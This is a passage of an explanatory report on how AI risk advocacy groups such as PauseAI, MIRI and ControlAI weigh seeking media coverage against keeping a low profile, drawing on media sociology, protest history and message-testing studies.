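# Media exposure or a low profile: how AI risk groups choose when authorities may respond

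## The groups and the two strategies

AI risk groups are organisations that campaign about catastrophic or extinction-level harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They want governments to slow, regulate or halt work on the most capable systems, and some also press the companies that build them. Most are small, with annual budgets from around £100,000 to several million dollars.

These groups have disagreed for years about how visible to be. The question usually comes up over a practical decision, such as whether a group of five people should accept a broadcaster's offer of an interview on that evening's news. If the interview goes well, viewers may join or donate, and a legislator's office may get in touch. The group may also gain standing, which means that journalists come to treat it as a source worth quoting and call again. But officials, company lawyers and people who despise the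 cause also watch the news, and any of them may decide to act against the group. If the group declines, the broadcaster may give the slot to a speaker the group would never have chosen.

Exposure means becoming visible and known by name to a wide public, mainly through broadcast and press coverage. Keeping a low profile means doing lawful work, such as private briefings, that avoids publicity but doesn't hide the organisation's existence. Strategies also differ in whom a group tries to influence. An inside strategy relies on direct contact with officials, legislators and company staff, while an outside strategy relies on mobilising the public through media, protest and petitions.

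The choice between an inside and an outside strategy is separate from the choice between media exposure and a low profile, although a protest needs an audience and a private briefing does not. ControlAI, a campaign group, mainly uses an inside strategy, lobbying British parliamentarians, but it also hired a blimp to fly over the AI Safety Summit in 2023, according to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, spent 2025 giving interviews to podcasts and news programmes while also talking to members of Congress, as MIRI (2025) told its donors. But MIRI still keeps part of its work out of public view, and wrote in a review of 2024 that some of it "requires discretion or timing".

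Exposure is a matter of degree, and one organisation can seek different levels of it in the same month. A memo to every MP reaches several hundred offices. An open letter covered by a magazine reaches many more people, though most will forget who sent it. A television interview shows viewers the speaker's name and face.

### Six organisations

PauseAI is a network of national and local chapters. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023. Its main demand is a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems. *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), by the director of the British chapter, gives the most detailed account of the network's scale. The chapter's staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year. Some 20 volunteers give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 turn up fairly reliably when asked.

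The chapter uses these resources for both public protest and lobbying. It co-organises marches. It also gathered the signatures of more than 60 British politicians for an open letter to Google DeepMind, helped to arrange a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025 and sent every MP a memo beforehand. A documentary screening in Parliament drew only two MPs, one peer and four or five staffers, as Miller conceded when a reader asked. He is glad of press coverage for protests but does not think persuading the wider public is the chapter's job. He argues that other organisations already spend heavily on that, and that most new supporters will join because of progress in AI itself.

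PauseAI does not allow its members to do anything illegal. By PauseAI's account, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. In February 2025, police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. A prosecution can bring more attention to a group that wants it. Later that year, someone from the San Francisco public defender's office jumped on stage at an event with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to serve him with a subpoena for the protesters' trial.

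Stop AI is also hostile to much of the AI risk field. Transformer describes its protesters interrupting a speaker at an effective altruism conference and shouting at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also warns about extinction from AI. Researchers who study social movements would call Stop AI a radical flank, the part of a movement whose demands or tactics are more extreme than the rest. A radical flank's conduct can help or harm other groups in the same cause, an effect called spillover. PauseAI US had reason to consider spillover in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its offices over reported threats from a man linked to Stop AI.

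ControlAI does not organise demonstrations. It came out of Conjecture, an AI startup run by Connor Leahy, in 2023, and Transformer calls it the most professionalised of the activist groups. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that ControlAI has criticised at length, so this praise does not come from an ally. ControlAI's most notable result is a statement on AI's extinction risk that British MPs and peers signed. It buys much of its publicity as advertising, which lets it control the wording, whereas a protest group depends on reporters for coverage.

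MIRI is the oldest of the six. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded it in 2000, and for most of its history it did technical research. In 2025 it spent about $7.1 million and had roughly seven people working on communications. Its main effort that year was a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Donations followed, though not only because of the book. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $3.4 million from a winter appeal, including a matching grant, then $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together, these donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

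MIRI does not help organise protests, though some of its staff join them as individuals. It seeks publicity to support the inside strategy. In its 2024 communications plan, the main audience is policymakers and their staff. Many of them cannot check technical claims themselves, so MIRI also tries to reach the advisers they rely on. It tries to reach the public as well, because elected officials want to please their constituents. MIRI expects to lose some invitations by being blunt, and accepts this for the sake of a reputation for candour.

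Encode and The Midas Project seek narrower attention. Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded as a student in 2020, works on legislation. It co-sponsored SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and had three full-time staff in 2025. The Midas Project, founded by Tyler Johnston, is a watchdog that compares AI companies' promises with their actions and publishes its findings, as in *The OpenAI Files* (2025). Neither group depends on marches or civil disobedience. But both name particular companies, and companies read what watchdogs write about them even when newspapers don't cover it.

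### From caution to open campaigning

Before 2023, people who worried about extinction from AI talked mostly to one another and to researchers, partly because of what they thought would help. MIRI expected any solution to be technical, so it spoke to people who might do the technical work. A worldwide agreement to stop seemed so hard to reach that there was little point in promoting it publicly. MIRI's chief executive, Bourgon (2024), describes this earlier thinking in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

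Well-wishers also worried about credibility, and told MIRI's communications manager to stay within the range of respectable opinion and save up status for when it would count. MIRI believed that many people at other organisations privately agreed with it but said something weaker in public.

Others feared that a mass audience would distort the message. The writer Anton Leicht argued in 2025 that a popular movement would probably fall for simple and misguided proposals, and would tie serious organisations to protesters whom the public sees as cranks. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, reported a fear that public involvement would turn AI risk into a partisan issue. All of this testimony dates from 2024 or later, when people were defending a change of course or resisting one, so it is an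 imperfect guide to what anyone was thinking in 2015.

Several events in 2023 upset the older view. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The same month Yudkowsky argued for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in a TIME article that was the magazine's most visited page for a week. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That autumn the leader of the US Senate opened a forum on AI by asking guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

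Bourgon says that MIRI then became less hopeful about finding a technical solution in time. It also became more hopeful about public communication, because ordinary people and officials had reacted more sensibly than it had expected. MIRI needed both changes to shift its strategy, since it would have had little reason to leave research it still believed in, and no alternative if it had thought the public unreachable. A dissent from within MIRI, printed with the post, argued that research remained its real advantage, and that well-grounded technical arguments put to government scientists and company decision makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments put to the public.

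Protests began the same year. Two people, one of them Joseph Miller, attended the first PauseAI demonstration in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office. On 21 October 2023 the network held protests in several countries, and it planned another for 1 November at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies were meeting for the AI Safety Summit. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), which was running its own small billboard campaign in London, noted that ControlAI was doing something bigger there. Within a few months the field had taken up street protest, paid advertising and opinion polling, none of which it had used a year earlier.

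Even so, the protests stayed small. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said in 2024 that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Some activists concluded that protest had to become harder to ignore. In September 2025 Reichstadter and others went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. He told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and that pressuring a company means coming back every day and being annoying. Hunger strikers usually address governments, so the choice to address companies suggests that these activists then expected little from governments. A fast is also lawful, so activists could escalate without the lawbreaking that separates Stop AI from PauseAI.

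### The autumn of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the groups had been trying for three years to get extinction risk taken seriously in the news. In September, current and former employees of AI companies achieved this in about a week. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, warned that the world was unprepared. A day later, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

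On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow its improvement of models. Altman agreed publicly, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to Brewster (2026) in *Dario is right*. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. MIRI noted that autumn that more than a thousand employees of AI companies had joined the calls for a possible slowdown. In Washington, the White House dismissed the danger and leaders in the House of Representatives held back, while Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, asked for binding federal law, according to IBTimes UK's *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans* (2026).

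PauseAI UK had not caused these events, but they brought it tens of thousands of sign-ups within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), a London local paper's report on the group's demonstration outside Downing Street on 15 September. A group controls only part of its own exposure. The same article shows how a message can change as it is repeated. It mentions warnings of a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", which looks like Hubinger's number, given for a ten-year period, combined with Coxon's date.

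A new nonprofit called Irreplaceable organized the next big demonstrations. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions had launched it in August, and on 20 October it held "Freeze AI Now" rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. Turnout was modest where reporters counted it. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students joined the walkout at Purchase, a campus of the State University of New York.

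PauseAI UK marched in London on 21 November, and reports of the turnout differ. *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, an Albanian-language report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı with interviews from the march, puts it in the hundreds. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, an article on a small AI news site, gives around 1,000 without saying who counted, and adds that PauseAI called it the group's largest rally so far.

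Gaps like this are normal. After the previous big London march, on 28 February 2026, PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 participants, while its co-organiser, Pull The Plug, estimated 500. Miller had roughly estimated that PauseAI's protests in Britain were doubling in size about every seven months. Starting from 300 in February, that rate gives a little over 700 by late November, which would fit "hundreds" and is not too far below 1,000. On any of these counts, only a small fraction of the people who signed up in September marched in November.

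### Who may respond, and to whom

Three kinds of actor may respond when a group becomes visible, and their powers differ. Governments can police a march, open an investigation or bring charges, but they can also invite the group to give evidence. AI companies cannot arrest anyone, but they can go to court, demand documents and pay for opposition. Transformer reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose the others. Hostile individuals and foreign actors don't need legal grounds to act. An individual can harass or threaten a spokesperson, and a foreign state can promote a group's message for its own purposes, leaving the group to explain the connection.

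Social scientists use the word repression for action by a state or private body that makes advocacy harder or riskier, from surveillance to prosecution. The term applies whether or not the action is justified. Arresting people who block a doorway counts as repression in this sense, even where the arrest is plainly legal. Repression may produce a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or membership because they fear the consequences. It may also backfire by increasing support for its target.

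A low profile probably protects a group most against hostile strangers, who have few ways to learn of a small group except through the media. It helps less with officials, who already know the group if it has briefed them, and hardly at all with a company that the group has criticised by name.

Authorities may also respond to an AI risk group by mistake. Since 2025, residents in many places have organised against the building of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. They are concerned about electricity, water and land, and a planning authority can address those concerns by refusing a permit. PauseAI wants an international agreement on training the most powerful systems, and moving a data centre to the next county would not advance that goal. The two camps also sometimes dislike each other's arguments. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told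 Transformer that they have trouble agreeing even on the facts about data centres' water use.

The groups are hard to tell apart from outside, and they increasingly protest together. Some of the protesters at OpenAI's offices in October carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners for that day including Evitable and Stop the AI Race, which oppose the race to build more powerful AI, alongside Food & Water Watch and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Pull The Plug marched with PauseAI in February, but Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* bases its case on misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the expansion of data centres, not on extinction. On 5 December, hundreds of people joined Pull The Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion in a march to Downing Street, with demands covering both AI controls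 and data centre growth. Mills reported that march and PauseAI's as steps in a single escalation.

Some organisers want the camps closer together. A speaker at the February march, quoted in Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, told the crowd that people with different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down. Others object to the shared label. When Transformer published its guide to the protest groups in November 2025, readers from PauseAI complained that it made them sound opposed to AI in general, and the editors added a note that not all the groups opposed all forms of AI. If a specialist newsletter can blur that distinction, a police officer or minister's aide who relies on headlines may well do the same and blame PauseAI for a fight over a substation.

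## What news coverage gives a small group and what it changes

Most people, including most officials, know small campaign groups only through the news, which seldom covers them. An editor has to pick a group's story over the day's others, and a reporter has to decide what the story is about. The group can gain members, donations, standing or a meeting with a politician only if readers or viewers then react. The story may also describe the group in a way its own members would not recognise.

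The sociologist Ruud Koopmans named parts of this process in *Movements and Media* (2004). A message has visibility if editors and producers give it space and prominence. It has resonance if other people react to it in public, and even critical reactions spread it further. Its legitimacy rises when supportive reactions outweigh critical ones. A message can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If a minister denounces a march on the evening news, millions of viewers learn about the march, but they hear about it from a critic.

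A small group has little power over its news coverage. *Movements and Media as Interacting Systems* (Gamson and Wolfsfeld, 1993) argues that movements need journalists more than journalists need them. A movement needs coverage to reach possible supporters, show that it matters and draw bystanders into its dispute. Journalists get drama and pictures from a movement, but they can also get those from other events. The group therefore usually does most of the adapting. Gamson and Wolfsfeld expected well-organised, professional groups to gain more standing than others and to get coverage closer to their own wording.

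### Which groups editors pick

In *Making the News*, Andrews and Caren (2010) tested a version of this on environmental groups in North Carolina. Andrews and another colleague had listed 478 groups active in the state in 2002 and surveyed the leaders of a random sample about their staff, members, tactics and issues. 187 groups took part, a response rate of 59%. Andrews and Caren then searched 11 daily newspapers for every news story, editorial and opinion piece from 2004 and 2005 that named one of those groups. They found 2,095 articles and scored each for prominence, so a front-page story with a photograph counted for more than a passing mention on an inside page.

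In those two years, 41% of the groups got no coverage. Andrews and Caren used a statistical model to compare groups while holding the other measured characteristics constant. The ratios here are converted from the model's coefficients. Groups that had organised or joined a demonstration in the past year got about 2.7 times as much coverage as those that had not. Groups with 400 to 3,199 members got nearly ten times as much as groups with fewer than 30. Groups with twice as many paid staff got roughly 60% more coverage. Andrews and Caren also rated how confrontational each group's strategy was, on a five-point scale that took in lawsuits, boycotts and disruptive action. Each extra point was associated with about 38% less coverage.

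When Andrews and Caren looked at strategy alone, groups that issued press releases and cultivated reporters got more coverage. But when they also accounted for the groups' staff, members and issues, the link became too weak to distinguish from chance. Groups that do a lot of press work probably tend to have the staff and members that attract reporters anyway.

These are correlations, and membership and coverage can each increase the other. But the survey came before the articles, and the pattern held when Andrews and Caren controlled for each group's coverage the year before. They measured the amount of coverage but ignored its tone, so a front-page story that mocked a group scored as highly as one that praised it. This is a more serious limit for anyone deciding whether to seek publicity.

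The results are mixed for AI risk groups. A peaceful demonstration costs little. Groups with no individual members got about five times as much coverage as the smallest membership groups, perhaps because reporters valued their expertise, which is encouraging for an organisation like MIRI. But local newspapers had little interest in distant or worldwide dangers. Only 1.9% of the articles mentioned global warming, although it was getting considerable national attention at the time. Local editors would be even less interested in extinction from AI.

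A group can partly get around this by going where reporters already are. Andrews told Ruvinsky, in *Making the News*, that new groups with little money should ask what newspapers routinely cover and make their own events relevant to it. A small AI protest at University College London in May 2023 got coverage this way. Sam Altman was speaking there the day after meeting the prime minister, the press was already following him, and many outlets mentioned the protesters. Involvement in lawmaking can also bring coverage. UCI's *Social movements and media coverage* (2017), an article on sociologist Edwin Amenta's work, reports that protests may grab attention but ties to policy help keep a movement in the news. Encode's work on bills may therefore bring it coverage it would not get by issuing statements.

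People easily overrate all these methods because they remember the protests that reached the news. In *From street to screen*, Wouters avoided this problem by starting with police records of every protest in Brussels between 2003 and 2010 and checking which ones television had covered. Nobody seems to have done this for AI protests, so readers can learn little from a group's press clippings about how often its efforts failed.

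### What the story turns out to be about

A group can get into the news without its argument being reported. In *Making Good News*, Amenta, Elliott and colleagues call coverage substantive if it takes a movement's issues, demands or policy claims seriously, and note that scholars often find protest coverage lacking in this respect.

Even a neutral news report can fail to convey what a group is demanding. On 17 September 2026, about two dozen people held a rally in San Francisco outside Dreamforce, a large software conference. Torrez (2026) covered it neutrally for a local television station in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, but the report's summary describes the protesters as expressing "their disapproval of artificial intelligence". Their target was narrower, the race to build ever more powerful systems, and a viewer might well have concluded that they objected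 to all AI, including ordinary office software.

The next day protesters marched outside the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) put "protests" in quotation marks and called the marchers "a small but vocal contingent". Five days later Welborn (2026) used the same headline on HotAir, another conservative site. Eastman's description may have been fair that day, but Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos*, for a San Francisco news site, that hundreds had marched on the same two companies and Google DeepMind in July.

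Critics who call a panic manufactured question whether the protesters are sincere and avoid having to answer their argument. They also treat good organisation as evidence against the protesters. A friendly reporter may take matching T-shirts as a sign that a group is serious, while a hostile one may take them as a sign that somebody is paying for it. In Koopmans's terms, the second post gave the march more visibility and resonance but lowered its legitimacy. Nobody has measured how readers of either site reacted, and many of them may have distrusted the protesters already.

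### How coverage changed Students for a Democratic Society

Coverage can also change the group itself. The best-known case is Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), an organisation of young American radicals in the 1960s. Todd Gitlin was its president in 1963–64 and later became a sociologist. His book *The Whole World Is Watching* (Gitlin, 1980) draws on his own experience, interviews and a close study of the news, mainly the *New York Times* and CBS.

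At first the coverage belittled SDS. Kirkus Reviews repeats some of Gitlin's examples. When SDS picketed Chase Manhattan over the bank's loans to South Africa, the *Times* story read "49 Arrested" and omitted the reason for the protest. When SDS led a march on Washington against the Vietnam War in April 1965, the paper described students and "a handful of adults" in "warm sunshine". Even so, the march brought SDS national publicity and a new period of growth, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Group Defined the Decade*. By the end of that academic year, SDS had more than 80 chapters and 2,000 official members.

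In October 1965 SDS became notorious for a campaign against the draft that it was not running. CBS presented it as a leader of draft resistance, although it had no agreed programme against the draft and a national staff of 12 to 15 people in a run-down Chicago office. Two newspaper columnists accused it of having a "master plan" to sabotage the war effort. They had taken the plan from suggestions in an SDS newsletter, all of which the group's council had rejected a month earlier. Senators then denounced SDS, and the attorney general spoke of possible prosecutions.

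The attacks brought in about a thousand new national members, which pushed the total past 4,000. Students around Chicago came to the office to sign up, and one explained that if SDS was going to be smeared as communist, it was a list worth being on. Others stayed away, and in Nashville the hostility became so strong that the chapter at Tennessee State closed.

Reporters now wanted immediate statements from SDS, which had no quick way of deciding what it thought. Its national secretary, Paul Booth, worked through the night on a statement with a few friends and read it to a packed press conference in Washington the next morning. They had barely consulted the members. Gitlin argues that this sort of attention turned leaders into celebrities, separated them from the people they led, and inflated the importance of revolutionary talk. A review that shares the book's title, *The Whole World is Watching*,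 adds that the media concentrated on extremist factions while they were still marginal. Newcomers who had learned about SDS from the news gradually displaced the founders.

*Fall 1968*, a history of SDS in that season, reports that the organisation was claiming 80,000 chapter members by November and that applications were arriving faster than its staff could count them. SDS broke apart the following year. But Gitlin accepts that the antiwar message had spread, so the cause may have benefited from what harmed the organisation.

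It is hard to say how much of this the media caused. The war was escalating and the government was drafting more young men, which would have sent angrier recruits to SDS even without CBS's coverage. Gitlin was also a member of the old guard that lost out. In These Times' *In Praise of The Whole World Is Watching* recalls how appalled he was by the gap between what he had lived through and what he saw in the news. SDS was one organisation in an unusual decade, so publicity may affect other groups differently.

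One part of the story probably does apply to small AI risk groups. Publicity can multiply a group's membership within weeks, and the new members join the group they have seen on television. PauseAI UK had about 20 steady volunteers when tens of thousands of people signed up in September 2026. If only one in a hundred of them became active, the newcomers would outnumber the people who had built the chapter.

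### What extinction warnings do to an audience

Studies of how people react to messages about AI risk measure different things. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked. Salience is whether a danger comes to mind without a prompt, or ranks high beside other problems. Willingness to act is whether people will sign, donate, write to a politician or march. Polls can show widespread concern about a danger that hardly anyone thinks about in a given week.

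News coverage raises concern about AI catastrophe. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, and no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. A group that wants to work with campaigners on those harms can cite this result, because some of those campaigners have argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from their issues. But participants were still much more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, and the experiments did not test whether the headlines led anyone to act.

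Few people have thought of AI as a leading extinction risk. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) estimates that 9% of British adults would name AI if asked for the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, against 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The answers might be different after the autumn of 2026.

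A single news story can make an issue more prominent in readers' minds, at least briefly. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a trial in which 2,573 British adults each read one of 100 real articles about disruptive environmental protests. They were more likely than 649 people who had read nothing to mention the environment as an issue. The trial would be worth repeating with articles about AI protests, because climate change was already familiar to these readers and AI risk may not be.

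Willingness to act is the disputed part. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings will not mobilise the public, for psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unreal to them. Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to dismiss messages such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of MIRI's book.

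A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested the argument. The researchers had written 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

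The survey supports less than Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from it. Their method ranks the themes, so one has to come last even if every message works. No comparison group went without messages, and nobody got the chance to sign or send anything, so the results can't show whether the extinction messages had no effect or just a smaller effect than the others. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One odd line, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality, lowered the score for mental health. Even the case for jobs is shaky, because people in the focus groups cared deeply about their work but rarely saw it as a reason for political action. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications organisations, which have an interest in the kind of campaign the paper recommends.

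Better evidence suggests the same thing, however. Social Change Lab, a British research group, proposed randomised experiments on AI messages in a funding appeal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, and published a trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the group compared how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured more than stated intentions. But signing a petition is about the least demanding form of activism, and regulation is a milder request than a pause. Environmental harm, the strongest theme in the British trial, was not among the six themes that the American survey tested.

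Both studies are about the average person, but a small group doesn't need the average person's support. If one British adult in a thousand joined PauseAI UK, it would have more than 50,000 members. A message could attract those people even if it bored or repelled nearly everyone else. Something like this may have happened in September 2026, when employees of AI companies warned of extinction and PauseAI UK's sign-ups soared. Trippenbach and colleagues had suggested that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such a message. That no longer looks like a good reason for a small group to give up on it. Extinction may still be a poor theme for a campaign that has to win over most voters.

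### What AI groups can show for their publicity

Most of what is known about the effects of AI groups' own press work comes from the groups themselves. According to Miller's *One year of PauseAI UK*, the march through London in February 2026 got the group into *MIT Technology Review*, *The Independent* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Miller doesn't say how many people joined or donated as a result, but does say that the chapter had no funding beyond the end of June, so national coverage had evidently not solved its money problem.

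The chapter's growth is also open to question. Miller's estimate that protests were doubling every seven months includes all 300 or so marchers in February. A commenter on his post pointed out that half of them had come with Pull The Plug, and put PauseAI's own turnout at roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years. These numbers rise, but they are too few and uneven to establish a steady growth rate, let alone to separate the effect of press coverage from that of AI progress.

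The most suggestive case is an August 2025 TIME story about PauseAI's open letter to Google DeepMind. The story established that the company had not given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A few months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Miller notes the sequence without claiming to have caused it, and Google may have had other reasons. But the story named one company and one broken commitment, which Google could fix fairly easily. A company facing a demand to halt the training of powerful models has no comparable way to end bad coverage.

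There is little evidence of what the 2025 hunger strikes achieved beyond the strikers' own impressions. Trazzi told Transformer that media and online attention to protests like his was a sign of public support. But a group can get attention without support, as SDS discovered, and nobody seems to have measured what the strikes did to opinion, recruitment or company policy. The effects of interviews are no easier to isolate. MIRI's staff gave many in 2025, but they were promoting a bestselling book in the same months, and donors were also watching AI improve.

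It is similarly hard to tell whether press coverage gives a group access to politicians. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *The complex agenda-setting power of protest*, study whether protest increases political attention to an issue, which they assume is necessary for almost any political goal. Even this modest test would be hard to apply to PauseAI UK, because its volunteers were lobbying MPs directly while the press was covering its marches. An MP who spoke in the December debate might have read the TIME story, the chapter's memo or both.

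The September sign-ups are the largest recorded gain for any of these groups, but PauseAI UK did not generate the news that produced them. The warnings came from scientists and staff at AI companies, the authoritative sources that reporters prefer. Still, the chapter was well placed to benefit. Miller had argued months earlier that a recognisable name and a high place in search results would make PauseAI grow automatically as concern rose. Someone who had just read that AI might kill everyone, and wanted to act, could find an organisation with an obvious name and a demonstration to attend. An organisation that worked only through private briefings would have been much harder to find, which is a good reason for a group to seek some exposure even in quiet years when it seems to achieve little.

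### The precedent of genetically modified crops

Public opinion can change a lot in a few years when events and coverage reinforce each other. The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s is a useful comparison for AI because large companies were promoting a profitable new technology that had not caused any disaster and that most people had barely heard of. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the technology rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

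Activists got attention without large crowds. Some dressed as superheroes and took over the headquarters of Monsanto, the seed company, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. Over the same years, news stories about GM food became more frequent and more negative, and the change in tone probably mattered more than the increase in stories. Opposition and hostile coverage rose together, so newspapers may have been reflecting their readers' views as well as shaping them.

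Two events that had no bearing on the safety of GM food did much to make Europeans suspicious of it. GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, during the mad cow crisis, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. A public that had just lost faith in official assurances about beef was ready to believe a story about reckless scientists and compliant regulators.

People who read those stories could also refuse to buy the food, and between March 1998 and the spring of 1999 the major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. Green parties sat in several governments, and individual countries could block approvals for the whole European Union. New approvals had stopped by 1999.

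AI risk groups have a harder task. Someone frightened by a report about superintelligence can't deal with the danger by shopping differently, and one medium-sized country can't stop the training of powerful models elsewhere. AI also offers its users obvious benefits, while GM food gave shoppers slightly lower prices at most. Opponents of data centres have an easier task. In early 2026 a petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a proposed centre. Signing takes less effort than marching, so the number doesn't show that six times as many people care about data centres as about extinction. But each person who signed knew which decision they were trying to change and who would make it.

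### Capture and polarisation

The campaign against GM crops succeeded in Europe, but its effect was blunt. By 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on fewer than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. The campaign's most famous slogan was "Frankenfoods", yet the US National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2016 that the GM foods then on sale were no riskier to eat than conventional ones.

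Anton Leicht objects to a popular movement for AI safety because he fears what amounts to a similar result. A mass movement has to recruit people with many different grievances, who will soon outnumber the specialists who started it, and simple slogans will spread furthest. He expects the movement to be "captured by reductive overtones", which will make careful proposals on the same subject harder to discuss.

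If the public debate shrinks to a choice between stopping AI and leaving it alone, an expert who wants detailed rules for testing AI models could lose a great deal. MIRI would lose much less, because it wants development to stop. Some of the disagreement about mass movements is therefore a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

Cathy Rogers, whose opinion Transformer presented alongside Leicht's, takes a more favourable view of public involvement, though she was not replying to him directly. She thinks many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects, and finds some of them "very rude and dismissive". She also points to the climate movement, whose many factions disagree about tactics but share the goal of slowing and reversing global warming. She suggests AI groups might find a common aim if they met regularly. Many people in the field doubt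 this because Hollywood writers, neighbours of a data centre and extinction researchers have so little in common.

Her defence of the public's intelligence doesn't fully answer Leicht's objection. The students who joined SDS in 1965 understood the war well, but they had joined the organisation they saw in the news, and its founders could no longer decide what it stood for. A shared goal would be a better answer, if the groups could agree on one. PauseAI has tried to settle its goal in advance. Felix de Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, said that it welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support the group's proposed solutions. Miller values the name PauseAI partly because it commits the organisation to its main demand and makes the message harder to distort. The group still can't control who speaks to the cameras, but a newcomer would find it awkward to argue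 for something else under that name.

Rogers has more sympathy with the fear of polarisation, which de Simone shares. American climate politics split along party lines as the movement grew, and he told Transformer that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". Both PauseAI US and PauseAI UK try to use language that favours neither party. The choice of subject matters too, because a group that campaigns mostly on one theme may gather supporters from one side without intending to. In the American message test, warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34.

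A few signs of a partisan split over AI risk appeared in the autumn of 2026. The Republican White House dismissed the extinction warnings while a Democratic senator called for binding law, and the posts about a manufactured panic appeared on conservative sites. This is thin evidence, and public opinion may not have split the same way. Staying out of the news would not protect a group from the split, because politicians and companies can turn AI into a party issue without its help. But if journalists come to associate a group with one party, the other party's legislators may stop returning its calls. For a group that relies on private meetings with both parties, that loss could outweigh the benefits of the coverage.

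## How one activist's threats or violence affect the rest

When a small group gets publicity, strangers find it, and the group can't check them all. One of them may threaten or attack someone. Reporters and police then look into that person's past, and a few messages on the group's chat server are enough to connect the act with the group. The public may blame the whole cause, and groups that had never heard of the person can lose members, donors or meetings.

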